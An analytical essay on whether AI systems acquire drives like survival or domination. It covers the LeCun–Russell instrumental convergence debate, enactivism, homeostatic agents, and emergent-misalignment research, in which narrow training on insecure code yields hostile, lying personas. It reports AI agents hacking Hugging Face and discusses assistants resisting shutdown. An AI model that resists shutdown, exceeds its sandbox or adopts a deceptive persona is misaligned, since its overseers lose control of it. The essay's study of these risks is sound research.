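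These two pressures give no obvious reason to expect a fear of death, care for offspring or a wish to rank above other models, and little reason to expect a drive to dominate people. Users are likely to abandon an assistant that bullies them, so competition for users should favour deference. A flattering assistant may still gain a great deal of influence over people who come to depend on it, even if it does not want it.

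Imitation complicates the prediction because, as Karpathy puts it, the pre-trained model is a "shape shifter" that can imitate any part of its training text, including the parts about tyrants, frightened soldiers and scheming courtiers. On his view, a model could therefore act domineering when the context suggests such a character, without having a standing tendency to do so. This is why he considers language models muddled examples of a non-animal mind.

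It also makes his view hard to test. If a model pleads for its life, one can attribute that to human writing, and if it does not, one can say that it never faced pressure to survive. Karpathy offers no experiment to separate these influences. One way would be to give copies of one pre-trained model different amounts of training for user approval. If he is right, flattery should increase with that training, while domineering behaviour should depend mainly on the character the prompt suggests.

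### The missing step

Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because the drive could have other causes. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* notes that the worry about power-hungry machines does not depend on evolution, since power and survival are useful for almost any goal.

Russell raised this objection with his example of a coffee-fetching robot soon after the article appeared, in an exchange that The Next Web (2019) covered on 10 October. LeCun answered that goals adopted as a means to something else are much weaker than built-in ones, and asked why non-social animals such as orangutans would otherwise not try to dominate. But an orangutan that finds its food alone has little to gain from ruling other orangutans. Even a perfectly calculating one would mostly leave the others alone, so the example does not show that goals adopted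 as a means are weak.

Zador's better reply, in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, was that killing people to protect a coffee delivery is like answering 642 and −638 when asked for two numbers that add up to 4. The answer is correct, but few people would think of it. He said that killing occurs to us only because violence is one of the main solutions people turn to. He is right that a strategy can work without being one that a system is likely to find. But some less violent strategies are also dangerous. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot could simply put a force field around its off switch, and Russell pointed out that this is one of the things he wants to prevent.

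LeCun's other replies were mostly about engineering. He said designers would include safeguards, correct the machine's objectives when something went wrong, and build other machines to stop any that misbehaved. Bengio thought the dispute came down to whether people could fix a mismatch between a machine's values and their own. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success and Russell was not. By this point the argument depended on whether engineers would notice and remove unwanted drives, rather than on evolution.

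### How LeCun and Zador have changed the argument

Neither appears to have withdrawn the argument, but both have changed the claims they make alongside it. In ThePrint's *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026), a report on a February conference, LeCun repeats that "Machines will only desire domination if we hardwire it into them." He now attributes the human desire to dominate to our being social animals who crave prestige, whereas the 2019 article attributed it to a survival instinct. The new explanation is better because it accounts for why a solitary orangutan can want to live without wanting to dominate.

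LeCun has also put more emphasis on drives that designers should add. Futurism's *Yann Thoughts* quotes him as saying that AI assistants "will simply have hardwired drives to submit and not dominate". In August 2025, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton proposed giving machines something like a mother's care for her child. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, LeCun replied that he had long advocated a more general version, in which machines could act only to achieve the goals people gave them, within built-in limits. These limits would include subservience, empathy and simple rules such as not running people over, and would serve the same purpose as instincts in animals.

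The 2019 article offered reassurance mainly by arguing that machines would lack certain drives, whereas the later proposal makes safety depend on engineers successfully giving them others. The article had already touched on this idea when it mentioned Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human being. But nobody builds current language models to LeCun's design. Developers influence them through examples and rewards and cannot simply write subservience into the weights, so LeCun's confidence in his own design is a poor guide to the systems people use now.

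Some of LeCun's recent reassurances do not mention evolution. In *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, the Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports that on 12 October LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction because current systems are not clever enough to control humanity. He added that progress would be gradual and that proper safety standards would make AI development safer than building jets. An argument from limited ability gets weaker as systems improve, while the 2019 argument was meant to hold however intelligent they became. LeCun still believes that humans will stay in charge of more capable systems, too. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that AI systems may become better than scientists at research, but "we will still be their boss".

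In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun said that such agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments that were supposed to contain them. If he is right, the agents had no drive to dominate, as the 2019 argument predicts, and Karpathy's account of systems built to complete tasks fits them well. But the lack of such a drive did not stop them from breaking into another company's systems, a risk the argument leaves open.

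Zador granted in 2019 that alignment was important and unsolved. By November 2024 he was calling it, in some sense, the most fundamental of the problems on which neuroscience might help AI. He told Middlebrooks that engineers who want a machine to pursue several objectives usually just add them together:

total = λ₁ × objective₁ + λ₂ × objective₂ + …

Each λ sets how much an objective counts. Zador considers this weighting crude and brittle. For a robot that has to wash dishes without stepping on anyone, enough clean dishes can outweigh a crushed foot if each λ is fixed. An animal's priorities change with its circumstances, so a hungry antelope stops caring about food when a lion appears. Zador does not think anyone understands how evolution achieved this or how to reproduce it in a machine. That is hard to reconcile with LeCun's 2019 claim that simple terms in the objective would easily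 prevent dangerous behaviour.

Zador also says that a robot need not value survival as highly as people do, and the ant shows that evolution can weaken this drive. But he would not want a robot to wander into a lava pit. Robots are expensive, so their owners have a practical reason to give them some tendency to protect themselves.

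## The body and having something at stake

Several philosophers and cognitive scientists think that nothing can matter to a machine until it has a body. An animal that backs away from a fire is protecting itself, while owners who stop a robot from driving into lava are protecting their money. These researchers think this difference explains why no current machine cares whether it survives. Whether they are right depends on what counts as a body.

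A system is embodied in the weak sense if it can sense and act on the world around it. Miller (2025) argues in *An Eye for an 'I'* that agents need embodiment in roughly this sense. A system is embodied in the strong sense if it must maintain its body to exist.

A robot vacuum cleaner has a body in the weak sense. It detects walls and stairs, steers around them, and returns to its dock when its battery runs low. If it runs out of power under a sofa, the owner can recharge it a month later and it will clean as before. A bacterium also senses and moves, but it has to take in food and use it to replace its own molecules and repair the membrane that holds it together. If it stops doing this, it falls apart and can't be restarted, unless it belongs to a species that forms dormant spores and has become one.

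This difference can affect behaviour. *The Enactive Approach* (Di Paolo and Thompson, 2012) describes evidence that a bacterium's metabolism often affects how it swims towards food, although biologists studied this swimming for decades as if it did not. Some species ignore a chemical they cannot digest, even though it excites the right sensors. If researchers block the digestion of one food, the bacteria stop swimming towards that food but still swim towards others. If another digestible food is already present, they stop swimming towards any of the attractants tested. A robot vacuum cleaner, by contrast, returns to its dock because of a battery reading, and would do so even if the reading were false.

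### From self-production to good and bad

Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, and Evan Thompson, a philosopher, defend enactivism, the view that thinking grows out of a living body's work of keeping itself going. The view began with the Chilean scientists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who coined the word autopoiesis for the way a living system continuously produces itself. The argument from there to values has roughly six steps:

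1. A living system is autopoietic. Its processes keep producing the parts on which those same processes depend.
2. The processes are precarious. Each would stop if the rest of the network stopped supporting it.
3. To keep going, the system needs matter and energy, so it must be open to its surroundings. To remain a distinct thing, it must also close itself off from them.
4. So it has to regulate what it exchanges with its surroundings, according to whether its own condition is improving or getting worse.
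5. Things can therefore be good or bad for the system itself, whatever an observer thinks of them.
6. Nothing is good or bad for a system that lacks this organisation.

A cell illustrates the first two steps. Its membrane keeps chemicals close enough to react, and the reactions make the material that repairs the membrane. Di Paolo and Thompson propose finding such loops by experiment. For example, turning down a thermostat changes a room's temperature, but unplugging the air conditioner ends temperature control, so only the second change reveals a process that the control depends on. They call a set of processes operationally closed when each one depends on others in the set and supports others in it. Such a network may still need things from outside, as plants need sunlight. The network is also precarious if outside support alone could not keep its processes running.

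The third step concerns a conflict that Di Paolo pointed out in 2005. A cell would dissolve without a membrane and starve inside a perfectly sealed one, so it has to let some things through and keep others out, and adjust which as its needs change.

A candle flame lacks what the fourth step adds. Heat vaporises the wax, and the burning vapour produces the heat. Each process stops without the other, so a flame arguably meets the first two conditions or comes close. But it does nothing different when the wax runs low. In *Autopoiesis, adaptivity, teleology, agency*, Di Paolo argued that self-production is not enough to explain how the world comes to have meaning for an organism. He argued that the organism must also be adaptive, regulating itself in relation to the conditions under which it can survive. A bacterium does this when it turns round as food becomes scarcer.

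The fifth step concerns value, not yet feeling. In *Could All Life Be Sentient* (2025), Thompson distinguishes the ability to respond to a stimulus from the ability to feel, so some things might be good for a bacterium even if it enjoys none of them.

The sixth step, which makes the claim about machines, is the weakest, because the first five describe one way for a system to come to have values without ruling out others. Di Paolo and Thompson would answer that the body's link to cognition is "constitutive and not merely causal", so that basic cognition consists of regulating oneself in order to survive. Anyone who accepts that definition will accept the sixth step too. But as with Swampman, deciding which words apply to a machine does not let us predict how it will behave.

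### Di Paolo's robot

Enactivists do not rule out a machine that cares about its survival. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (April 2026), Di Paolo calls such a machine "not inconceivable". It would need a body, though the body need not be humanoid. Its parts would have to depend on one another and on exchanges with the outside, with no guarantee that these dependencies would hold.

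Di Paolo imagines a robot whose skills weaken when it doesn't use them, but which may overheat when it works. It has to manage its temperature and energy while maintaining the skills it needs to do so. If someone gave it a job, it might ask whether the job could wait until tomorrow. Di Paolo says that such a robot "would not be indifferent to anything it does". He used to ask his students whether they really wanted an autonomous robot, since it would probably refuse to go to Mars.

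Di Paolo's robot makes the theory more concrete and shows that it requires less than the word "self-production" suggests. The robot has to maintain a set of skills and a safe temperature, but it does not make its own motors or casing. Many laptops already slow down when they get hot, but a laptop that shuts itself off keeps all its software, whereas the robot would lose abilities by resting. Engineers could build something similar with a learning system whose weights fade without use, but they have little commercial reason to, because customers want machines that work on demand.

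Quanta's essay says that what a chatbot says "has no bearing on what it is". That is true of a finished model answering a user, but during reinforcement learning a model's answers determine how the algorithm changes its weights, so they affect what the model becomes. The model still lacks most of what Di Paolo asks for, because its weights do not decay when it is idle and it does no work to maintain them.

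He also says that a system that really cared would care about existing before it cared about finishing anyone's task. On this view, an assistant that avoids shutdown only to finish its job does not care about surviving. But for someone trying to switch it off, the fact that it avoids shutdown may matter more than whether it cares.

### Inherent values and acquired preferences

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) combines the enactive argument with natural selection. Evolution has given animals internal stand-ins for selection, which stop harmful actions before they kill the animal. The psychologist Donald Campbell called these vicarious selectors. An animal that ate every berry it found would not live long, but a bitter taste makes it spit out a poisonous one in time.

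These selectors form layers. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, and an animal that can recognise a thorn bush and imagine the pain can avoid it without touching it. According to Heylighen, even a cell membrane is a primitive selector, because it admits food and keeps out toxins. No single score combines these judgements, and which one prevails depends on the situation, as with Zador's antelope.

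Heylighen calls the result inherent values and contrasts them with the acquired preferences he accepts that language models have. A model learns from text what people approve of, and human feedback reinforces this, so it can imitate human value judgements very well. But these preferences do not regulate a metabolism or protect a body. Heylighen also denies that a robot body would solve the problem. Apart from its sensors, a robot is mostly hard, inert material that needs only electricity, while an animal's hormones, cells and organs react to small changes in the conditions that keep it alive.

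The distinction is reasonable but less sharp than it looks. Like Butlin, Heylighen compares training with natural selection, and he describes reinforcement learning as a form of vicarious selection. On this view, a bitter taste and a model's trained reluctance to give a certain answer both stand in for an outside test. The test was survival and reproduction in the case of the taste, and the approval of the people who trained the model in the case of the reluctance.

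Acquired preferences can therefore count as human-like dispositions in the sense used so far, which requires only that the trigger and behaviour resemble the human ones. Heylighen defines values in general as systematic preferences, and a model that consistently refuses to help build a bomb has such a preference. If researchers also found an internal state that caused the refusals across many contexts, the preference would meet the stronger, causal standard. The only remaining question would be whether the model feels anything. Heylighen denies that it does, because he thinks feeling requires a living process that events can help or harm.

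He does offer one reason to treat acquired preferences as shallower even as behaviour. If a conversation seems to upset a model, the effect disappears when the text of the conversation is deleted, whereas an upset person has altered hormones and tense muscles and may act differently for days. This is a real difference between the passing moods of models and people. It is weaker evidence of a difference in standing tendencies, because a model's tendencies lie in its weights and survive the deletion, just as a person's hot temper survives the end of a quarrel.

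A harder question is whether an acquired preference can be a drive, which pursues something for its own sake. Heylighen says that a language model's goals are always subordinate to goals that people give it. A refusal shows that they need not be the goals of the person using it. He would reply that they are then the developer's. But people did not choose their taste for sugar either, and they still eat cake for the sake of eating it. Where a preference came from does not tell us whether the system now pursues it as an end. (Heylighen also denies that machines will seek survival as a means to other goals, which is a separate dispute.)

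### The functionalist reply

Functionalists hold that what makes a state hunger is what causes it, how it affects other states, and what behaviour it leads to, regardless of what the system is made of. If having something at stake is a way of being organised, a machine could be organised that way too.

Di Paolo and Thompson reply that precariousness is the fact that each part of a system will fail unless the others keep it going, not a function that any part performs. A programmer can write a line of code that reduces a simulated creature's energy at every step, but the code doesn't need that energy to keep running. They conclude that a program can model part of precariousness but never all of it.

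The comparison works only for some things, since a model of a river is not wet but a model of an adding machine does add. A program might care about survival if caring is a way of selecting actions, but it cannot if caring is like being wet. Di Paolo and Thompson themselves report that Egbert and colleagues reproduced much of the bacterial behaviour in a computer model in which a simulated metabolism influenced swimming. Although nothing in the computer was in danger of dying, the simulated bacteria moved towards food and away from substances that blocked their metabolism, and they stopped seeking food when they had plenty.

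Human fear also seems to depend more on signals than on danger. Carbon monoxide has no smell, so it can kill people who never try to leave the room. A horror film can make people grip their seats when nothing threatens them. An enactivist can fairly answer that people have such signals only because their ancestors had bodies that could die. That makes a precarious body necessary for fear to arise in animals, but it does not show that a machine needs one to behave the same way, if engineers or training can supply a similar signal.

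### Machines that regulate themselves

In 2019 Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed building machines that regulate their own internal state, as living bodies do. They suggested that this could give a machine something like feelings, which it could use to judge its own behaviour, and might also help it adapt when the world changes.

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tested a small version of having something at stake. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits. At regular intervals, for instance every 100 images, the network could "ingest" the current digit or reject it. Ingesting a digit from 0 to 4 lowered the network's learning rate, which is the size of the adjustment it makes after each example, and ingesting a digit from 5 to 9 raised it. To decide, the network simulated a copy of itself with the changed learning rate, and it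 ingested the digit if the copy was more accurate than itself on recent images.

The researchers then made the world unstable by swapping the labels of two randomly chosen digits, so that every picture of a 0 might count as a 9. With no swaps, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate did slightly better than the self-regulating one. With 500 swaps in each pass through the data, or one every 100 images, the fixed network's accuracy fell almost to chance while the self-regulating network kept improving. They found the same pattern with pictures of clothing. They did not compare their network with ones that use standard methods for adjusting learning rates, so the advantage may not require anything like a need.

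It is also doubtful that the network had much at stake. The researchers say that misreading a digit can lead the network to mispredict the digit's effect, which damages its later learning. In the pseudocode printed with the paper, however, the network receives the effect it predicted, even if it misread the digit. The rule for choosing also compares accuracy at a task the researchers set, so the network regulates itself in order to classify pictures well.

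Homeostatic reinforcement learning comes closer to hunger. As *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, ordinary reinforcement learning leaves the choice of reward more or less arbitrary, while this version derives it from the agent's internal state. A quantity D, called the drive, measures how far that state is from its ideal value, or set point. The reward for each step is

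r = β(D before − D after)

where β is a fixed scaling factor. Suppose the set point for energy is 0, D is the square of the energy level, β is 100, and a meal adds 0.1. A hungry agent at −0.5 that eats moves to −0.4, so D falls from 0.25 to 0.16 and the reward is 9. An agent already at 0 that eats the same meal moves to 0.1, and its reward is −1. The value of food changes with need, which goes some way towards the flexibility that Zador missed in machines whose objectives have fixed weights.

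In *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021), the agent's internal state changes continuously, so the agent has to keep acting to hold it steady. In simulations, it learned behaviour that helped it survive. A follow-up, *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024), describes an agent in a square enclosure, where it has to consume different resources according to its needs.

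Man and Damasio had foreseen that machines which look after themselves might be dangerous, and proposed giving them empathy as well. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, investigated what that would require. They based their simplest simulation on experiments in which capuchin monkeys passed food to a neighbour through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, has food and can eat it or pass it to a partner, who cannot act. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

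The possessor learned under four conditions. In the first, it regulated only its own energy. In the second, it could also see the partner's energy. In the third, it could not see the partner's energy, but its drive was coupled to the partner's, so that half of the partner's hunger counted towards its own. The fourth condition combined seeing and coupling. Possessors without coupling rarely passed food, even when they could see that the partner was starving, but those with coupling fed it. Coupled possessors that could see the partner's energy passed food more often when the partner needed it, while those that could not tended to pass food indiscriminately.

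The same thing happened when the agents had to carry food along a row of five positions, and again when both could move around a two-dimensional field. In the field, an accident sometimes left one agent unable to move, and a coupled agent would fetch food and revive it.

In another version, the possessor saw only the partner's outward "expression", a set of five numbers that depended on the partner's energy. It learned what expressions meant from its own, then used this to interpret the partner's, much as Soares suggests people understand others by using the machinery of their own minds. On the row of five positions, the pair lasted about 350 steps when the possessor could only observe, about 2,150 with coupling, and between 2,600 and 2,800 with both. Reading the partner this way works only because both agents express their states in the same way, which a machine and a person would not.

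In *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, Sanyal (2026) built an agent whose planner considers only its own predicted internal state. The agent got no separate reward for its partner's welfare, but a connection between the two, called coupling, let the partner's distress affect that state. The agent fetched food and passed it to the partner. It stopped when Sanyal cut the connection or shuffled the partner's signal, but not after a sham operation that left the connection intact. These results are not very surprising, because coupling makes the partner's welfare part of what the agent learns to improve. When staying alive took more energy, coupling no longer guaranteed a rescue. Sanyal does not claim that the agent has empathy or altruism, and notes that explicit rewards can also make artificial agents help. Self-regulation is therefore one way to produce helping, and a machine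 may not need it.

The failures in the capuchin simulation are more informative about the enactive argument. The possessor's run ended when its partner starved, but it still did not learn to feed the partner unless the partner's hunger entered its drive. This was only a limited threat to the possessor's continuation, since the program reset and its weights survived. But the result fits the carbon monoxide example. What a system learns to protect depends on which signals guide its learning, and a threat to its continuation that never affects those signals may not change its behaviour.

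An enactivist would want a machine whose computing depends on maintaining its own hardware, and *Mortal Computation* (2023) proposes a foundation for building one. The simulated agents are far from this, because their energy is just a number and their designers chose the set points. The experiments therefore cannot show what a machine would do if its existence were really at risk. They still show that agents with no living body and no evolutionary past can learn to eat when their energy is low, stop when it is high, and feed a partner whose hunger affects them.

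### What people and models learn without the senses

Another argument for needing a body is about knowledge. A system that has never touched, tasted or moved anything may be unable to understand what people care about, and so unable to behave as they do for the right reasons.

People born blind provide some evidence against this. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, cite studies in which people born blind or with very limited sight understood colour concepts and responded to them much as sighted people do. They seem to have learned a good deal about colour from language. But they also had living bodies and their other senses, and touch carries some of the same information as sight. The studies therefore show that people can know about colour without seeing it, but not what a mind with no senses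 at all would know.

Language models allow a more extreme test. Xu and colleagues compared four models' ratings of about 4,400 English words with people's ratings from two large surveys. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images. Seven of the rating scales covered qualities not tied to particular senses or movements, such as how good or bad a word seems, how exciting it is, and how easy it is to imagine. Six scales asked how much people experience what a word refers to through a given sense, and five asked how much they experience it by moving a given part of the body. The models responded that they had no bodies, so the researchers changed the question to how human beings experience each word.

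They then tested whether a model agreed with individual people less well than those people agreed with one another. In 16 of 28 comparisons on the seven general scales, they found no evidence that it did. The same was true of 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement, and all six of these involved GPT-4. The researchers suggest that people may seldom describe movements in words, or that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body.

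Learning from images seems to have helped. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales closely related to vision, and how closely a scale related to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement. For Gemini and PaLM, the figure was 26%. The models in each pair also differed in other ways, so images may not explain all of the improvement. But if images do help, sensory experience comes in degrees, and a model could gain some of it without a body. Either way, learning from text alone is inefficient. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a model such as GPT-3 learned from as much text as a person could read in 20,000 years.

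Their main tests used models from 2023. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In one of two tests, the models rated how strongly a word relates to emotion, colour, movement and so on. The best model's ratings correlated at about 0.76 with people's, compared with an estimated human ceiling of 0.87. Larger models did better.

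In the other test, the models were given abstract words such as "justice" and listed associations. People often mention feelings and other inner states. The models mentioned these much less and relied more on words that go together in language. The researchers measured how closely the kinds of association each word produced in the models matched those it produced in people. The best correlation was about 0.38, while the estimated ceiling for people was 0.97, and larger models did not reliably do better. A second set of words gave almost the same result.

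So the models encode a good deal of information about how words relate to feeling, but it does not come up in their responses as it does in people's. The lack of a body may not fully explain this. Models with only pre-training were moderately closer to people, which suggests that turning a model into an assistant widens the gap.

### Knowing and wanting

None of this directly measures motivation. A person born unable to feel pain can learn exactly what a hot stove does to skin and still leave a hand on it too long, so knowledge of what is good or bad for a body can exist without the corresponding drive. Something like a drive can also exist without that knowledge, since a bacterium swims towards sugar with no concept of it.

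A language model's poor grasp of movement is therefore weak evidence that it lacks a will to survive, and its good grasp of which words people find pleasant or frightening is equally weak evidence that it finds anything pleasant or frightening. GPT-4's ratings of how good or bad words seem correlated at 0.93 with people's average ratings, and it learned this from text, images and feedback that people produced. This undermines the claim that a system needs a body of its own to learn what people value.

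Such knowledge can still shape what a system does when something else prompts it to act, such as a user asking it to play a frightened person or training that rewards it for acting like one.

The word lists of Chlapanis and colleagues are closer to a test of dispositions than the ratings are, because they record what a model produces without being told which aspect of a word to consider. But listing associations is very different from making a choice. An assistant that seldom mentions feelings when asked what "death" brings to mind might still keep itself running when it learns it is about to be deleted.

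## Human text as a route to human-like dispositions

A language model's training text contains many accounts of people in danger, and the model learns from them by predicting the next word. This task does not require the model to avoid danger itself. To develop that disposition, the model also has to represent the motives of the people in the text, and then come to act consistently on one set of those motives.

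### Why prediction rewards a grasp of motives

At each point in a document, the model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The training algorithm compares these probabilities with the word that actually follows and calculates the loss:

loss = −ln(probability assigned to the actual next word)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A model that was certain of the right word has a loss of 0, and the loss grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0. The average loss is the error that gradient descent reduces.

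In the story mentioned earlier, Linda asks David for a reference without knowing that he wants the same job. When Marks and colleagues gave the story to a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had only been pre-trained, the model ended it with David giving her a lukewarm reference. Suppose that "lukewarm" is also the next word in a real document. A model that has connected the reference with David's own hopes might give that word a probability of 0.8, which is a loss of 0.22. Another model, which has learned only that some references are warm and others are not, might give it 0.5, which is a loss of 0.69.

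The difference grows over a longer text because the probabilities of successive words multiply. If ten words depended on David's motive in this way, the first model would give the whole sequence a probability of about 0.11 and the second about 0.001.

Most words offer no such advantage, since grammar and topic are enough to predict them. A model could also reach 0.8 by a shortcut, such as learning that "lukewarm" often appears near "rival". This shortcut fails when the story changes. If David wants Linda out of his department, he has a reason to write a glowing letter, and if he is scrupulously fair, he may write an honest one. Over billions of documents, a model does better if it can work out what a person with particular beliefs and aims would do.

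However, the loss measures only how well the model predicts the text. Representing David's ambition improves the model's predictions, but being ambitious itself would not, and a few lines later it may have to predict what Linda does when she finds out.

### From many characters to one

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues proposed the persona selection model as an account of the second step. They say that many others had put forward the general idea before them. It has four parts:

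1. Pre-training produces a network that can simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters, and real and fictional AI systems.
2. Post-training gives the network examples of how one character, the Assistant, responds. Each example favours the kinds of character that would respond that way.
3. The network ends up simulating a fairly specific Assistant, with traits that it learned from the characters in its training text.
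4. So the Assistant's traits largely determine how the finished system behaves.

The second part resembles weighing evidence about a stranger. Suppose a network assigns a 99% probability to the Assistant being an honest programmer, who leaves a security hole in 1% of programs, and a 1% probability to its being a saboteur, who does so in 50%. After one training example in which the Assistant leaves a hole, the probability of the saboteur rises to 34%, and after two it rises to 96%. Marks and colleagues think a strict version of this view, in which training only reweighs such hypotheses, is probably too strong.

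Further training might reuse characters a network learned in pre-training instead of building something new. Evolution made wings, flippers and hands by modifying the same forelimb bones. Gradient descent probably also adapts existing machinery more easily than it builds new machinery, and a pre-trained network already has machinery for simulating beings with goals.

If a model can learn human-like dispositions from human text, an assistant can acquire dispositions that nobody intended to train into it. A developer who rewards patience and helpfulness would also favour other traits that tend to accompany them in the people and characters of the training text.

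### Training on insecure code

This account implies that training one narrow behaviour can change unrelated ones, if the same sort of character tends to show both. The best-known evidence is an experiment by Jan Betley and others, which *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends. Betley's team fine-tuned a finished assistant, meaning they trained it further on a small set of examples. In these examples, a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole that the user didn't ask for and isn't warned about. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment.

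Two control experiments narrowed down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become hostile, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. The assistant's answers in the second control were identical to those in the original experiment, but they no longer suggested a malicious author.

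In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same spread after training OpenAI's GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. A version trained to give wrong advice on car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. The effect also appeared when the researchers rewarded another model, o3-mini, for bad answers without showing it any examples. A reward is a single number and carries far less information about how a hostile character talks than a written answer does, which makes it more likely that the model already had such a character available. Training a misaligned GPT-4o on only about 120 examples of secure code brought it almost completely back to normal.

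The hostile character takes over only partly. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four openly available models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, using 5,400 examples each time. The models then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 17% to 35% of the time. If training had only reweighed two simple hypotheses, as in the programmer example, that many examples would have left no doubt about which one to favor.

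One reason may be that other hypotheses fit the examples equally well, such as that the assistant is malicious only in certain settings. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 25% when the model was instructed to format its answer as Python code.

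They found a similar effect in models trained on insecure code written for teaching. GPT-4.1 still seemed harmless on the standard questions, but when the researchers phrased them as requests for class materials, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect. Presenting the insecure code as teaching material therefore removes the hostility in ordinary conversation but may leave a disposition with a narrower trigger, much as a glass wrapped in packing is still fragile.

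### What rewording the request shows

The persona selection model explains the teaching example well, because a helpful person would write bad code on request. But there is a simpler explanation, and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) support it in *Inoculation Prompting* with a case that has little to do with character. They trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers to mathematics questions, written entirely in capital letters, and it learned both habits. When they put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example and left it out after training, the model learned to use capitals but answered in English.

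One proposed explanation is that, with the instruction, the model already gives the Spanish words a high probability, so the loss is lower and gradient descent changes the model's general behaviour less. The same technique works on insecure code. When the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" preceded every training example, models still learned to write insecure code but mostly did not become hostile elsewhere.

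The effect of rewording is weaker evidence for personas than the spread of hostility is. It shows that training changes a model less when the context already explains the answer, whether the answer suggests that the speaker is malicious or just that they speak Spanish.

Tan and colleagues also trained a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and found that it became somewhat misaligned. This result is awkward for the persona account because few people would have expected such tastes to go with ill will towards humanity. The line about an evil assistant reduced this effect too, which suggests that the training had somehow favoured malice, but it does not explain why.

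### Looking for characters inside the network

If training selects a character that already exists, researchers should be able to find some trace of it in the network. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared GPT-4o's features before and after training on bad advice, picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased most, and steered the model with each.

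The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment was usually active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Several other influential features were related to sarcasm. Because the researchers changed the features directly, the results are evidence that the features help cause bad behaviour, not just that they accompany it.

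Vetter and colleagues repeated the experiment on their four models. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a single feature related to "evil" and "uncensored" assistants produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful training. Features chosen at random from those that training had changed almost never had such an effect.

To find the human writing behind these features, they then searched a million web documents for the ones that activated the features most. They found stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. This collection was a substitute for the models' own training text, which is not public, and a document that activates a feature did not necessarily help create it. Still, the result fits the idea that the hostile character came from things people wrote.

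Training the models further on those documents mostly made them incoherent and did not reliably make them hostile. But when another language model wrote new questions and answers based on the documents, training on these made about 10% of Gemma 3's answers misaligned, and its answers remained coherent. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the question-and-answer form may attach an existing character to the role of assistant. The language model's phrasing may also have mattered.

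The helpful character also seems to exist before post-training. *The Assistant Axis* describes a direction in a network's activity that tracks how close the model is to its default assistant character. According to Marks and colleagues, the same direction exists in models that have only been pre-trained, where it appears to represent helpful, professional human characters. Some emotional conversations can push a post-trained assistant away from its usual position along this direction.

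Training may do more than select a character, though. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models answer a questionnaire about morals while playing 100 different people. GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme ratings 19% of the time before it was trained on insecure code and 73% afterwards. Models trained this way also gave less consistent answers when they played the same person repeatedly. Costa and Vicente conclude that the training damages a model's ability to tell characters apart, in addition to moving the Assistant towards a worse character. Training on secure code caused much of the same damage, raising extreme ratings to 48%, so insecure code is only part of the explanation.

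### "Our ancestors"

AI assistants sometimes describe themselves as if they were people. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it referred to "our ancestors", "our bodies" and "our biology". They argue that the network draws on human characters when it simulates the Assistant, and so sometimes portrays the Assistant as human.

The example is weak because almost any popular article on the subject uses the same words, so a network could reproduce them without representing the speaker as human. A better example is a Claude model that was running a vending-machine business and told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Articles about vending machines do not usually contain such promises, so the model seems to have worked out what a human shopkeeper might say and added details about clothing.

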